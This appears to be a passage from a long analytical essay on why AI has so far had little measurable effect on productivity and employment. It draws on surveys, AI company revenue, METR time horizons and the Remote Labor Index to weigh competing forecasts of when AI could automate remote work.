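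The surveys agree more closely on how lightly people use AI. According to 金融界, only about 10% of workers use it every day, and firms tend to use it in a few functions, such as IT or marketing, and relatively little in research and development. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that generative AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but that fewer than half of workers use it in most of them.

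*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

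The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% on average and cutting employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, but even that is less than 1% a year, far below the thresholds that Erdil and Barnett use. Executives know their own firms well but have no special insight into what AI will be able to do in 2029, so their forecasts are better evidence about their plans than about the technology.

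A later survey of American executives, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026), was more positive. The executives reported productivity gains, mainly through innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, but measured gains lagged behind the ones they perceived. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies talking to investors about productivity increasingly mention AI. Companies have a reason to tell investors that their AI spending is working, so these mentions are weak evidence that it is.

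The clearest sign that AI has affected employment is among young workers. 金融界 describes a study, cited in the Federal Reserve paper, of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. After large language models arrived, their employment fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Employers mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissing staff. These occupations are a fairly small part of the labour market, so the fall can hardly show in national employment.

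### Data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on, have had a more visible effect. But a new data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody does anything useful with it afterwards. The spending is evidence of what investors expect from AI, but it cannot show whether AI is making other firms more productive.

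The spending is very large. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts it at about $840 billion a year for data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them, or 2.5% of American GDP. Some of this would have happened without the boom, so he considers only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports, and Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imported goods. The direct contribution to GDP is therefore about:

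1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

Furman's full estimate, from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, is also about 0.3%. Including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%. Carollo and colleagues put the import share at only about half, according to 金融界. The direct contribution would then be about 0.65% of GDP, even though this is one of the largest peacetime building programmes in American history.

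Investment in AI may also displace other investment. The economy was already close to full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages building houses and factories. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that weaker housing investment is for now offsetting the upward pressure on rates.

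Furman's simulation excludes gains from using AI. He believes these gains have begun to appear, but only "if you squint", and he calls the signs debatable.

### What customers pay

Revenue is a more direct measure of what people get from AI, since customers seldom keep paying for something they find useless. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in November for its planned public share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) report its contents. OpenAI has published no such filing, and its figures come from an unnamed person, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10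 Billion in Third Quarter*.

| Quarterly revenue, $ billion | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI | about 3.8 | about 6.7 | 10.0 |

The two rows are not quite comparable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind.

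The two companies together took in about $27 billion in the quarter, roughly five times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, they would take in $108 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, but even if AI were worth five times its price to them, that value would be about 0.5% of world output. Revenue can therefore grow rapidly while economists can hardly detect the effect on the economy.

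The money also comes disproportionately from a small number of heavy users. Rijo reports that by the end of September, about 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic also put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. Much of the growth therefore came from existing customers using AI more, which most firms have not yet done.

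In a written debate in November 2023, Erdil guessed that leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion or $100 billion a year after ten years. By the time of his conversation with Barnett, he expected this by 2028 or 2029, and he said he had been too pessimistic because he had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger. He called the revenue figures probably the most informative development of the past year, and more relevant than progress in mathematics or programming. Even his revised forecast was too late for the $30 billion figure, since Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

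Customers pay $27 billion a quarter for AI, which is also evidence against the strictest form of Barnett's suggestion that the economy may need all the pieces of AI together. In that form, the existing pieces would be worth almost nothing until the last one arrives. The revenue is consistent with a weaker form, in which the existing pieces have some value but far less than the full set would have, because $108 billion a year is still tiny beside the tens of trillions of dollars that the world pays its workers.

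Neither company's finances have settled yet, so a forecast based on a year of their figures risks being too high or too low. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue. Anthropic's loss was smaller, at $567 million, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

### Slow adoption and reorganisation

Economists tend to attribute the small effect to the long time firms take to make good use of a new technology. A speech published by the San Francisco Fed (2026) uses the example of electricity, which took nearly 100 years to go from the first generators of the 1830s to raising productivity across the economy. This exaggerates the delay caused by adoption, because factories could buy hardly any electricity for the first half of that period. The delay was about 40 years counting from the first central power stations in the 1880s. The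 large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, rather than just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor.

Computers are a closer comparison. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas recalls the economist Robert Solow's complaint in 1987 that computers were everywhere but did not show up in the productivity figures. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, but by 1997 computers were also far better than in 1987, and many more of them were connected to one another. We therefore cannot tell from this history how much of the delay was due to firms that had not reorganised and how much to computers that could not yet do what firms needed.

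A Federal Reserve speech (2026) cites an estimate that generative AI spread through workplaces as fast as computers did after IBM released its personal computer, but adds that nobody knows how deep this adoption goes. Carollo and colleagues think that large gains may require firms to build AI into their main processes, reorganise and spend on training, according to 金融界. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically lead to measurable productivity gains.

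A rough calculation shows how small the effect of light use should be. The Nightly recommends looking at how widely people use AI, how intensively, and how much it improves each task. Suppose 41% of workers use AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, or about 4% of their time, and produce 30% more during those hours. The 1.5 hours is the executives' figure, and the 30% is only an assumption, though Imas reports that studies of individual tasks have found anything from modest gains to more than 50%. The effect on total output is then:

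0.41 × 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5%

If 80% of workers used AI for a quarter of their time, the gain would be:

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 6%

That is about twelve times as much, and it requires no new competences. Light use can therefore easily explain why AI has not yet added several per cent to output, but not why growth has not reached 30% a year, because even the larger figure is a one-time gain that firms would take years to achieve. Growth of 30% a year would require AI to do far more than make people 30% faster at some of their tasks.

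Slow adoption is also hard to separate from missing competences, because people may use AI lightly on account of what it can't do. An employee may use it for only 1.5 hours a week because it cannot do anything useful in the other 38.5, and a firm may postpone reorganising because the agent it tried needed constant supervision.

The best evidence against this as the whole explanation comes from Bick and colleagues. If AI could not help with a task, we would expect almost nobody doing that task to use it. But they found that AI use differed substantially among workers doing very similar work, and concluded that who adopts AI may matter as much as which tasks it can help with. However, some of the workers who don't use AI may have tried it and stopped for good reason, and those who do use it may not benefit.

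### Gains that the statistics miss

Some of the effect may be real but unmeasured. According to 金融界, about half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, mostly to find information and to write. When someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer to explain a tenancy agreement, GDP may even fall. The Federal Reserve speech mentions that some workers also use AI without telling their managers, so executives can hardly report the effects of that use. An employee who uses AI to finish a report early and then goes for a walk has benefited, but the firm's sales per employee stay the same.

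Statistics can also understate productivity while firms are learning to use AI. A company that has its staff spend a month redesigning their work around AI still pays their wages, and its output probably falls. National accounts record most of this as a cost, although the company has gained know-how that may be useful for years.

These measurement errors could make a true effect of 1% look close to zero, but they could hardly hide a transformative one. If the economy grew by 30% a year, people would notice the extra houses, cars and surgical operations even without statistics. Mismeasurement can also make AI's effect look too large. For example, attributing the recent rise in productivity growth to AI would credit it with the effects of changes in immigration.

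### Models that came out too recently

Most of the evidence is older than the strongest models. The executives answered by January 2026 and described the previous three years, and AI was far less capable for much of that time. The Federal Reserve economists finished most of their work in June. Anthropic then took in $17.0 billion between July and September, slightly more than in the first half of the year. So at least half of the company's paid use in 2026, measured by revenue, came too late for either study.

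This explanation can be tested soon. If the newest models have already made the difference, executives who answer the same questions in early 2027 should report much larger effects. The explanation is also convenient, because people can repeat it for as long as developers keep releasing better models. Someone could have said in 2023 that GPT-4 was too new to show in the statistics, but by 2026 people had had three years to use models at least that good.

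The recent growth in use doesn't show whether Erdil or Barnett is right. If large economic effects appear in 2027, the models may have acquired one decisive competence or a dozen useful ones, or firms may have started using abilities the models already had.

### How much a small effect should change our minds

Erdil's inference can be put as a calculation. Suppose we consider two possibilities equally likely at first: that AI lacks many competences, or that it lacks only one. If AI lacks many, a small effect so far is what we would expect, so suppose its probability is 0.95. If AI lacks only one, Barnett would say that the effect could still easily be small, so suppose its probability is 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that many are missing:

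(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

Seeing a small effect has raised the probability from 50% to only 54%. But if a small effect would be surprising with one competence missing, with a probability of 0.3, the result is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.76

All these numbers are illustrative, but they show what the two men need to argue about. Nearly everything depends on how likely a small effect would be if AI lacked just one competence, and this depends mainly on how strongly competences complement each other. Suppose that with strong complements, one missing competence keeps the effect small 95% of the time, and with weak complements only 20% of the time. Someone who is 80% sure that complements are strong should use:

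0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

Someone who gives strong complements a chance of only about 13% gets 0.3. Economists' low estimates of elasticity, for the whole economy and for software, point towards the first figure, although one software company got round its bottleneck by automating much of its code review, which points towards the second. On balance the first seems closer, which makes Erdil's inference rather weak.

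Slow adoption weakens this evidence further. Suppose there is an even chance that slow adoption would have kept the effect small regardless of what AI could do. The probability of a small effect then rises from 0.95 to 0.975 if many competences are missing, and from 0.3 to 0.65 if one is. The probability of the many-competences view falls from 76% to 60%, because a small effect was likely on either view.

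The figure of 0.95 may also be too high. A system that lacks many competences still has many others, which should be worth something. Erdil himself guessed in 2025 that AI would make world or American output in 2030 about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, or up to about 1% a year. The measured effect by 2026 was probably below that pace. If we lower the 0.95 to 0.8, to match the second figure, the small effect is no evidence for either view.

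The conclusion also depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who already thought it 80% likely that many competences were missing, perhaps because of the history of surprises that Erdil describes, would end up at 83% or 93% instead of 54% or 76%. Most of that confidence would come from what they already believed. Further years of small effects are also not independent evidence, because if strong complements kept the effect small in 2025, they would probably have done so in 2026 too.

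The small effect so far limits which single competence could be missing. If half of all tasks did not require it, automating that half could double output per worker, even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. Output per worker has not risen by anything close to that. Unless slow adoption is the reason, the few-capabilities view therefore implies that nearly every task depends on the missing competence. Continual learning and the ability to notice one's own mistakes are plausible candidates, but understanding video is not.

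### Looking inside firms that have fully adopted AI

National statistics mix firms that use AI for everything with firms that use it to write the occasional email. Firms that have reorganised their work around AI would be much more informative, because slow adoption cannot explain a small effect there. The rival explanations predict different things about them:

| Main reason for the small effect | Inside firms that use AI throughout | In other firms, if models stopped improving |
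|---|---|---|
| One missing competence | Limited gains; people do the same kind of work in every occupation | Little further gain |
| Many missing competences | Limited gains; people do different kinds of work in different occupations | Little further gain |
| Slow adoption | Large gains already | Gains that keep growing for years |
| Mismeasurement | More and better work, but little change in recorded sales | Gains that people notice but statistics miss |
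| Models too recent | Gains that began with the newest models | Rapid gains for a year or two |

The first two rows matter most to Erdil and Barnett, but productivity measurements can't distinguish them, so someone would have to record what the remaining workers do. If lawyers, accountants and engineers all spent their days reminding AI of what it had learned the week before, one missing competence would be holding back all three professions. If the lawyers were calming clients, the accountants were chasing missing receipts and the engineers were judging whether bug reports were true, several competences would be missing.

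Employment has fallen among young workers. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues suggest that beginners do more of the simple, standardised work that is easy to write down, while experienced employees have specialised knowledge and know their company. We would expect roughly this pattern if AI's main weakness were that it cannot learn on the job. But experienced employees are also better at planning, judging other people's work and handling unusual cases, so the same pattern could arise because AI lacks several competences.

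Existing studies provide only part of the evidence needed. The software company whose developers doubled their output of proposed code changes had put no limit on AI spending, so it is close to a full adopter. But the study didn't measure what customers gained from those changes. Baslandze and colleagues studied more typical firms, but most of them had adopted AI only shallowly.

Comparing heavy and light users of AI would also mislead. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI, so heavy users would probably look more productive even if AI did nothing. It would be better to follow the same firms before and after they reorganise. Better still, a company with a hundred similar branches could choose fifty at random, give them AI tools, training and redesigned jobs, and compare their sales and hours with those of the other fifty.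 After a year, it could give all hundred a model that learns on the job. If continual learning is the one missing capability, productivity should then jump in nearly every kind of work at once in the fifty reorganised branches, and rise much less in the others.

### Present uses are a poor guide to future ones

Barnett warns that nobody can project AI's eventual effect from its effect so far. Erdil's argument doesn't depend on such a projection, because he uses the small effect so far to infer how many competences AI still lacks. Someone can accept that inference and still reject the projection, as Erdil does. He makes the fuller case against projecting from present uses in his March 2025 essay.

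His evidence is that people who projected from the AI of their own day kept missing what came next. When the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 which jobs computers might take over, they assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation a machine could meet. Neural networks soon made this unnecessary by learning from examples. Other economists then described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not the later ones that write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and could not do. Erdil points out that it did not mention answering questions, understanding a text, generating images, programming or mathematics, which were the abilities people talked about most nine years later.

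Erdil applies the same criticism to Acemoglu's forecast of a gain of less than 1% over ten years. He considers it a reasonable estimate for a better version of today's language models but a poor one for AI in general, because it starts from the tasks that language models could already affect and leaves out those that only later systems will be able to do.

The history supports him on capabilities, but less so on economic effects. Every ability missing from Ng's table has since arrived, yet by 2026 the Federal Reserve's economists could still find only a small effect on productivity. Someone who had foreseen all of these abilities in 2016 would still have been wrong to predict an economic transformation within ten years. Past surprises therefore give good reason to expect more new capabilities, but they don't show that the next few will affect output more than the last few did.

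Erdil also accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For example, he wrongly expected sales growth for existing kinds of AI to slow as sales rose, and extending the past trend would have given a more accurate forecast.

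## Forecasts made by counting the capabilities still missing

Forecasters can extend a trend for tasks that AI already does, but they have no trend to extend for a capability that no system has shown yet. Two methods try to address this by measuring the pace of earlier progress. Hanson asked experts what fraction of the distance to human level their field had covered in twenty years. Besiroglu and Erdil counted unlocks, the arrivals of broad new capabilities such as fluent language, and asked how many more AI needs.

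### Twenty years of progress as a fraction

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson looked back over about twenty years of research on probability in AI, the area he knew best. The most impressive system at that year's conference wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of the sentences as true, and only 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson guessed that the field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level abilities since the early 1990s, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

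If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the time left is:

years left = 20 / f − 20

This gives 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%, or 400 and 200 counting from the start of the period.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. Their answers ranged from under 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for natural language processing, with analogical reasoning at 5% and robotic grasping under 1%. Two experts on constraint satisfaction, which includes problems like timetabling, said programs had already reached human level twenty years earlier.

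The method can be tested on language. Claire Cardie, who gave the 20% answer in 2013, had worked in the field for twenty years. Her figure implies another 80 years of work. In 2016 Henry Kautz put progress in language at 10%, which implies another 180 years, although he had noticed acceleration in the previous five. Language models were holding fluent conversations by the early 2020s.

The method fails here because it assumes constant speed. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance and its total progress doubles every five years. It will reach 80% after twenty years and human level within 22, rather than the 380 years forecast by assuming constant speed. That assumption also has the strange implication that human-level AI would need vastly more computation than evolution can have used to produce the human brain. If the computation available to researchers grew a thousandfold in twenty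 years, another 380 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 1,000¹⁹, or 10⁵⁷.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to two sets of answers. Those from Hanson's sample of about 15 experts implied a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, while the 107 usable answers from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers implied 36 years. Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while those from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. Newcomers may overrate recent work, or they may have seen only the years when progress was fast. The second explanation seems better, since 67% of all respondents said progress was accelerating.

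AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If the economy needs every field, the date depends on the slowest one, and an answer of 1% for robotic grasping would mean 1,980 more years. If it needs only one or two, most of the survey is irrelevant. The fraction method therefore still depends on how many competences matter, which is disputed.

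### One unlock every three years

Besiroglu explained the second method when he and Erdil spoke to Patel in April 2025. Over the previous ten years, he said, AI had learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language fluently, then to reason abstractly and write code. That is about one advance every three years. The computation used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the same period, so each advance had taken about three orders of magnitude.

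The dates are slightly imprecise. Besiroglu measured the growth in computation from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Three unlocks in the 13 years since then would be about one every four years.

He thought there was room for only three or four more orders. Beyond that, data centres, power supplies and chip factories would take up a sizeable share of world output. To turn a count of missing capabilities into a date, one also has to assume what happens after the limit. Suppose the largest training runs keep growing tenfold a year for four years, roughly the past pace, and then grow tenfold only every eight years as chips get cheaper. Counting from 2025 gives:

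| Missing capabilities | Date at one per three years | Orders of magnitude needed | Date at one per three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2031 | 6 | 2045 |
| 4 | 2037 | 12 | 2093 |
| 8 | 2049 | 24 | 2189 |

With two capabilities missing, the first four orders of magnitude of computation take four years and the last two take sixteen. The dates diverge because the calendar method projects progress at the old pace even after growth in computation slows. Computation grew steadily in the earlier period, so both methods fit the record equally well, and it gives no basis for choosing between them now. The dates also depend heavily on how fast computation grows after the slowdown. If it grew tenfold every five years instead of every eight, the dates in the last column would be 2039, 2069 and 2129.

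The computation method leaves room for only one more unlock before the slowdown. Barnett, who had started from three or four missing domains and a wait of 10 to 15 years, conceded part of this in his conversation with Erdil, agreeing that another nine orders of magnitude would be "quite a lot more than our current level".

Erdil doubts that better algorithms would make up for slower growth in computation, because he thinks most of the important improvements take large experiments to discover and work only in large models. The transformer fits this description, since its advantage over older designs grew with scale. If he is right, progress in algorithms will slow at about the same time as growth in computation.

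### Choosing what to count

Besiroglu's three unlocks were chosen after they had happened. Someone else starting in 2012 might add image recognition, speech recognition, image generation and protein folding, which would make seven unlocks in 13 years, or about one every two years. Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, since anyone who defines the fields afterwards can pick those where progress was good.

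A longer list doesn't distort the forecast if the forecaster divides past and future capabilities equally finely. If three unlocks took nine years and three remain, the same pace implies another nine years. Splitting each unlock into three parts gives nine past and nine remaining, so the forecast is still nine years. But a forecaster who counts three broad unlocks in the past and nine narrow ones in the future will predict 27 years. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to remember a solved problem under a single name, such as "language", while they know an unsolved one through its many separate failures. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since someone who counts "agency" as one item may be combining a dozen problems.

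Counting also assumes that unlocks queue up. Several research groups can work on several problems at once, and this weakens the link between how many capabilities are missing and how long the last one takes. Suppose each missing capability has the same chance of arriving in any given year, with an average wait of six years, and none depends on the others. The average wait for the last of n capabilities is then:

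6 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

That is 9 years for two capabilities, 12.5 for four and about 16 for eight, so four times as many capabilities take less than twice as long. The real situation is probably somewhere between this and solving them one at a time, since some capabilities depend on others. For example, learning on the job depends on noticing failures.

The computation method also has trouble with reasoning, the most recent unlock on the list. Patel's point that reasoning took little extra computation and Besiroglu's that it rested on years of earlier work can both be right, because Patel is measuring the final step and Besiroglu the work leading up to it. A step that adds 1% to computation adds only 0.004 orders of magnitude, while the three orders in Besiroglu's count are the computation developers used to reach the point where that step would work. Besiroglu expected agency to look similar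 in hindsight, as something fairly simple that had needed years of groundwork.

This makes the method hard to use in advance. Nobody could have known in 2023 whether the groundwork for reasoning was complete, and nobody can know this now about the capabilities still missing. Erdil told Barnett that researchers would probably find some new approach to agency as they scaled up, then put more resources into it, as they had with reasoning. He did not expect agency to come from simply training bigger versions of the same model.

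### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon offers a way to follow progress on agency without deciding what counts as an unlock. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures the difficulty of each by how long a skilled person takes or would take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, so its horizon at 80% reliability is a quarter of its horizon at 50%.

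In its January update, METR (2026) put the original trend at one doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the spring of 2025, Patel told Erdil that this trend would bring tasks of a month or a year within reach by 2030. Progress has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

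A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. If that rate continued, models would be able to complete a month's work (about 170 hours) in autumn 2027 and a year's work (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

Forecasters have had trouble even over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, much sooner than the forecaster had expected. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

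The horizons are uncertain because people have seldom done the longest tasks under test conditions. In its January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour horizon as low as 12 hours or as high as 62, but it would shift the date for a year-long task by only about four months, since 2.3 is little more than one doubling.

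The tasks' omissions are a larger problem. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because computers can check the answers. It is unclear whether progress on other kinds of work has accelerated as much.

METR's November tests included a few tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

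AI's time horizons may be far shorter in ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated them from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Naam's figures for 80% success as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A gap of that size equals about three years of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, though part of it could arise because employees hand over unusually vague or hard tasks.

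### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether agents can do paid work outside software. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and just under $600 each. An agent has to complete the whole project, and its score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where its work meets the standard a client would expect from a professional.

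| Date | Highest automation rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The testers gave these models better supporting software than earlier models had, so the higher scores are not due to the models alone. The November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

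A percentage cannot keep multiplying, so the odds of success are a better guide to the trend. They rose from about 1 in 39 to 0.7 in thirteen months, a 27-fold increase. Another increase of the same size would take the automation rate to 95% by the end of 2027. That extrapolation assumes the remaining projects are no harder in kind than the ones agents have already completed, and Erdil would dispute that assumption.

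The index also helps show how far skill in software carries over to other work. A model with a horizon of 27 hours should finish about half of all 25-hour tasks, and more than half of a set that includes many shorter ones. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed only about 21%. Evidently some of the ability to work for a long time transfers to animation and architecture, but far from all of it.

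The projects are easier than most jobs because they are self-contained. The budget doesn't change halfway through, and the agent doesn't need to know what the client disliked last time.

### How the predictions of 2025 turned out

Agents in early 2025 were poor at ordinary web tasks. Barnett told Erdil that when he tried OpenAI's Operator, it kept rereading the same pages and could not get past a page whose button did not say "next". Erdil nevertheless expected agents to be able to book a flight by the end of that year. He was almost certainly right about the ability, since it would be odd if a model could finish Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots but not fill in an airline's booking form. The deadline is harder to judge, because he didn't say how often an agent had to get the right seat at the right price to count as booking "properly". An agent that makes a costly mistake once in twenty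 bookings might pass or fail.

Erdil also predicted that another capability on a par with mathematics would arrive before the end of the decade. He thought it would probably not be agency, but might be coherence over long contexts or a real understanding of images and video. His prediction about agency looks doubtful, because the most striking progress since then has been in agents that carry out long pieces of work, and completing a 25-hour project requires some planning and correction. But it also requires coherence, so part of the progress may be due to better coherence rather than agency. Agents are still weak at some simple business decisions, such as how much stock to order in the simulated produce business. The decade has three years left, and Erdil could still say that agency in his sense has not arrived.

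Besiroglu proposed a stricter test of agency, in which an AI system downloads an arbitrary new game from the online shop Steam and plays it to the end. The game would have to come out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have read tutorials or discussions of earlier versions. He said success would be a substantial reason to change his mind. Claude's wins at Pokémon do not meet this standard, since walkthroughs exist for both games, but they show that a model can now pursue a goal through a long game.

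Besiroglu's other test was OpenAI's revenue. He gave the company perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion and said that $500 billion would change his mind. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales were running at about $40 billion a year.

### Each forecaster's median date

The debaters gave these median dates in the spring of 2025. Where somebody gave a number of years, the table adds it to 2025.

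| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI can do every job that people could do remotely | about 2055 | Erdil and Barnett, March |
| Erdil | The same | about 2045 | Patel, April |
| Erdil | The same | about 2045 | Erdil, April |
| Besiroglu | The same | 2040 or 2041 | Patel, April |
| Erdil | Growth above 5% a year | about 2060 | Erdil and Barnett, March |
| Barnett | Growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 | Erdil and Barnett, March |
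| Barnett | Growth of 30% a year | 2045 or slightly later | Erdil and Barnett, March |

Besiroglu did not name a year. He told Patel to take Erdil's date and shorten it by five years or 20%.

Erdil's forecast for remote work was 40 years in a November 2023 debate, 30 years in March 2025 and about 20 that April. In March, Barnett asked him why he did not "update all the way", since a forecaster who sees that his revisions always go in one direction should already have made the next one. Erdil answered that he had not revised his view often enough to show a bias. His April revision makes Barnett's objection look stronger.

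Erdil based the April figure on a different kind of argument, which does not require a list of missing capabilities. Part of it extends the revenue of the chip-maker NVIDIA. The other part asks when all the world's AI systems together will do as much computation as all human brains. He estimated that a dollar would buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in twenty years' time. If the world then spent $10 trillion a year, data centres could perform:

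(10¹³ × 3 × 10²⁰) / (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second

He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform about 8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. This assumes that AI will use computation roughly as efficiently as the brain does. If AI is ten times less efficient, twenty years is still about right, but if it is a thousand times more efficient, it could have enough computation much sooner.

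A median can also misrepresent a forecaster's view. In March Erdil gave perhaps a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, and in April he gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. He thought the next few years were unusually promising because computation would still be growing fast, but that the wait could be long if AI did not succeed in that time. Two people can therefore agree fairly closely about 2030 and still have medians decades apart.

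Others now expect much faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the 2023 debate, had dates about ten times closer than Erdil's. In November, a group that includes him forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. That forecast covers only one kind of work, though, while the dates in the table concern all remote jobs or the whole economy.

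### Whether fast progress in agency favours either view

Progress since spring 2025 is a good reason to move Erdil's dates earlier. The Remote Labor Index is a strong candidate for the kind of agency measure he asked for, because it uses work that clients paid for and its scores have risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

The progress is weaker evidence about how many capabilities AI still lacks. A supporter of the few-capabilities view can point out that 41.3% of 240 projects is about 99. Since there are only about ten projects per field on average, these successes probably extend well beyond one or two fields. Such broad improvement suggests that the lack of the same capability had been holding back many kinds of work.

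The weak results on judgement, however, suggest that a general ability to plan and correct mistakes has not arrived, because it should have helped with designing a useful evaluation as well as with finishing a piece of software. Newer benchmarks also find many failures. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12% on a test of agents in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) That score deserves less weight than the results on judgement, because people who design a new benchmark usually choose problems that current models cannot solve.

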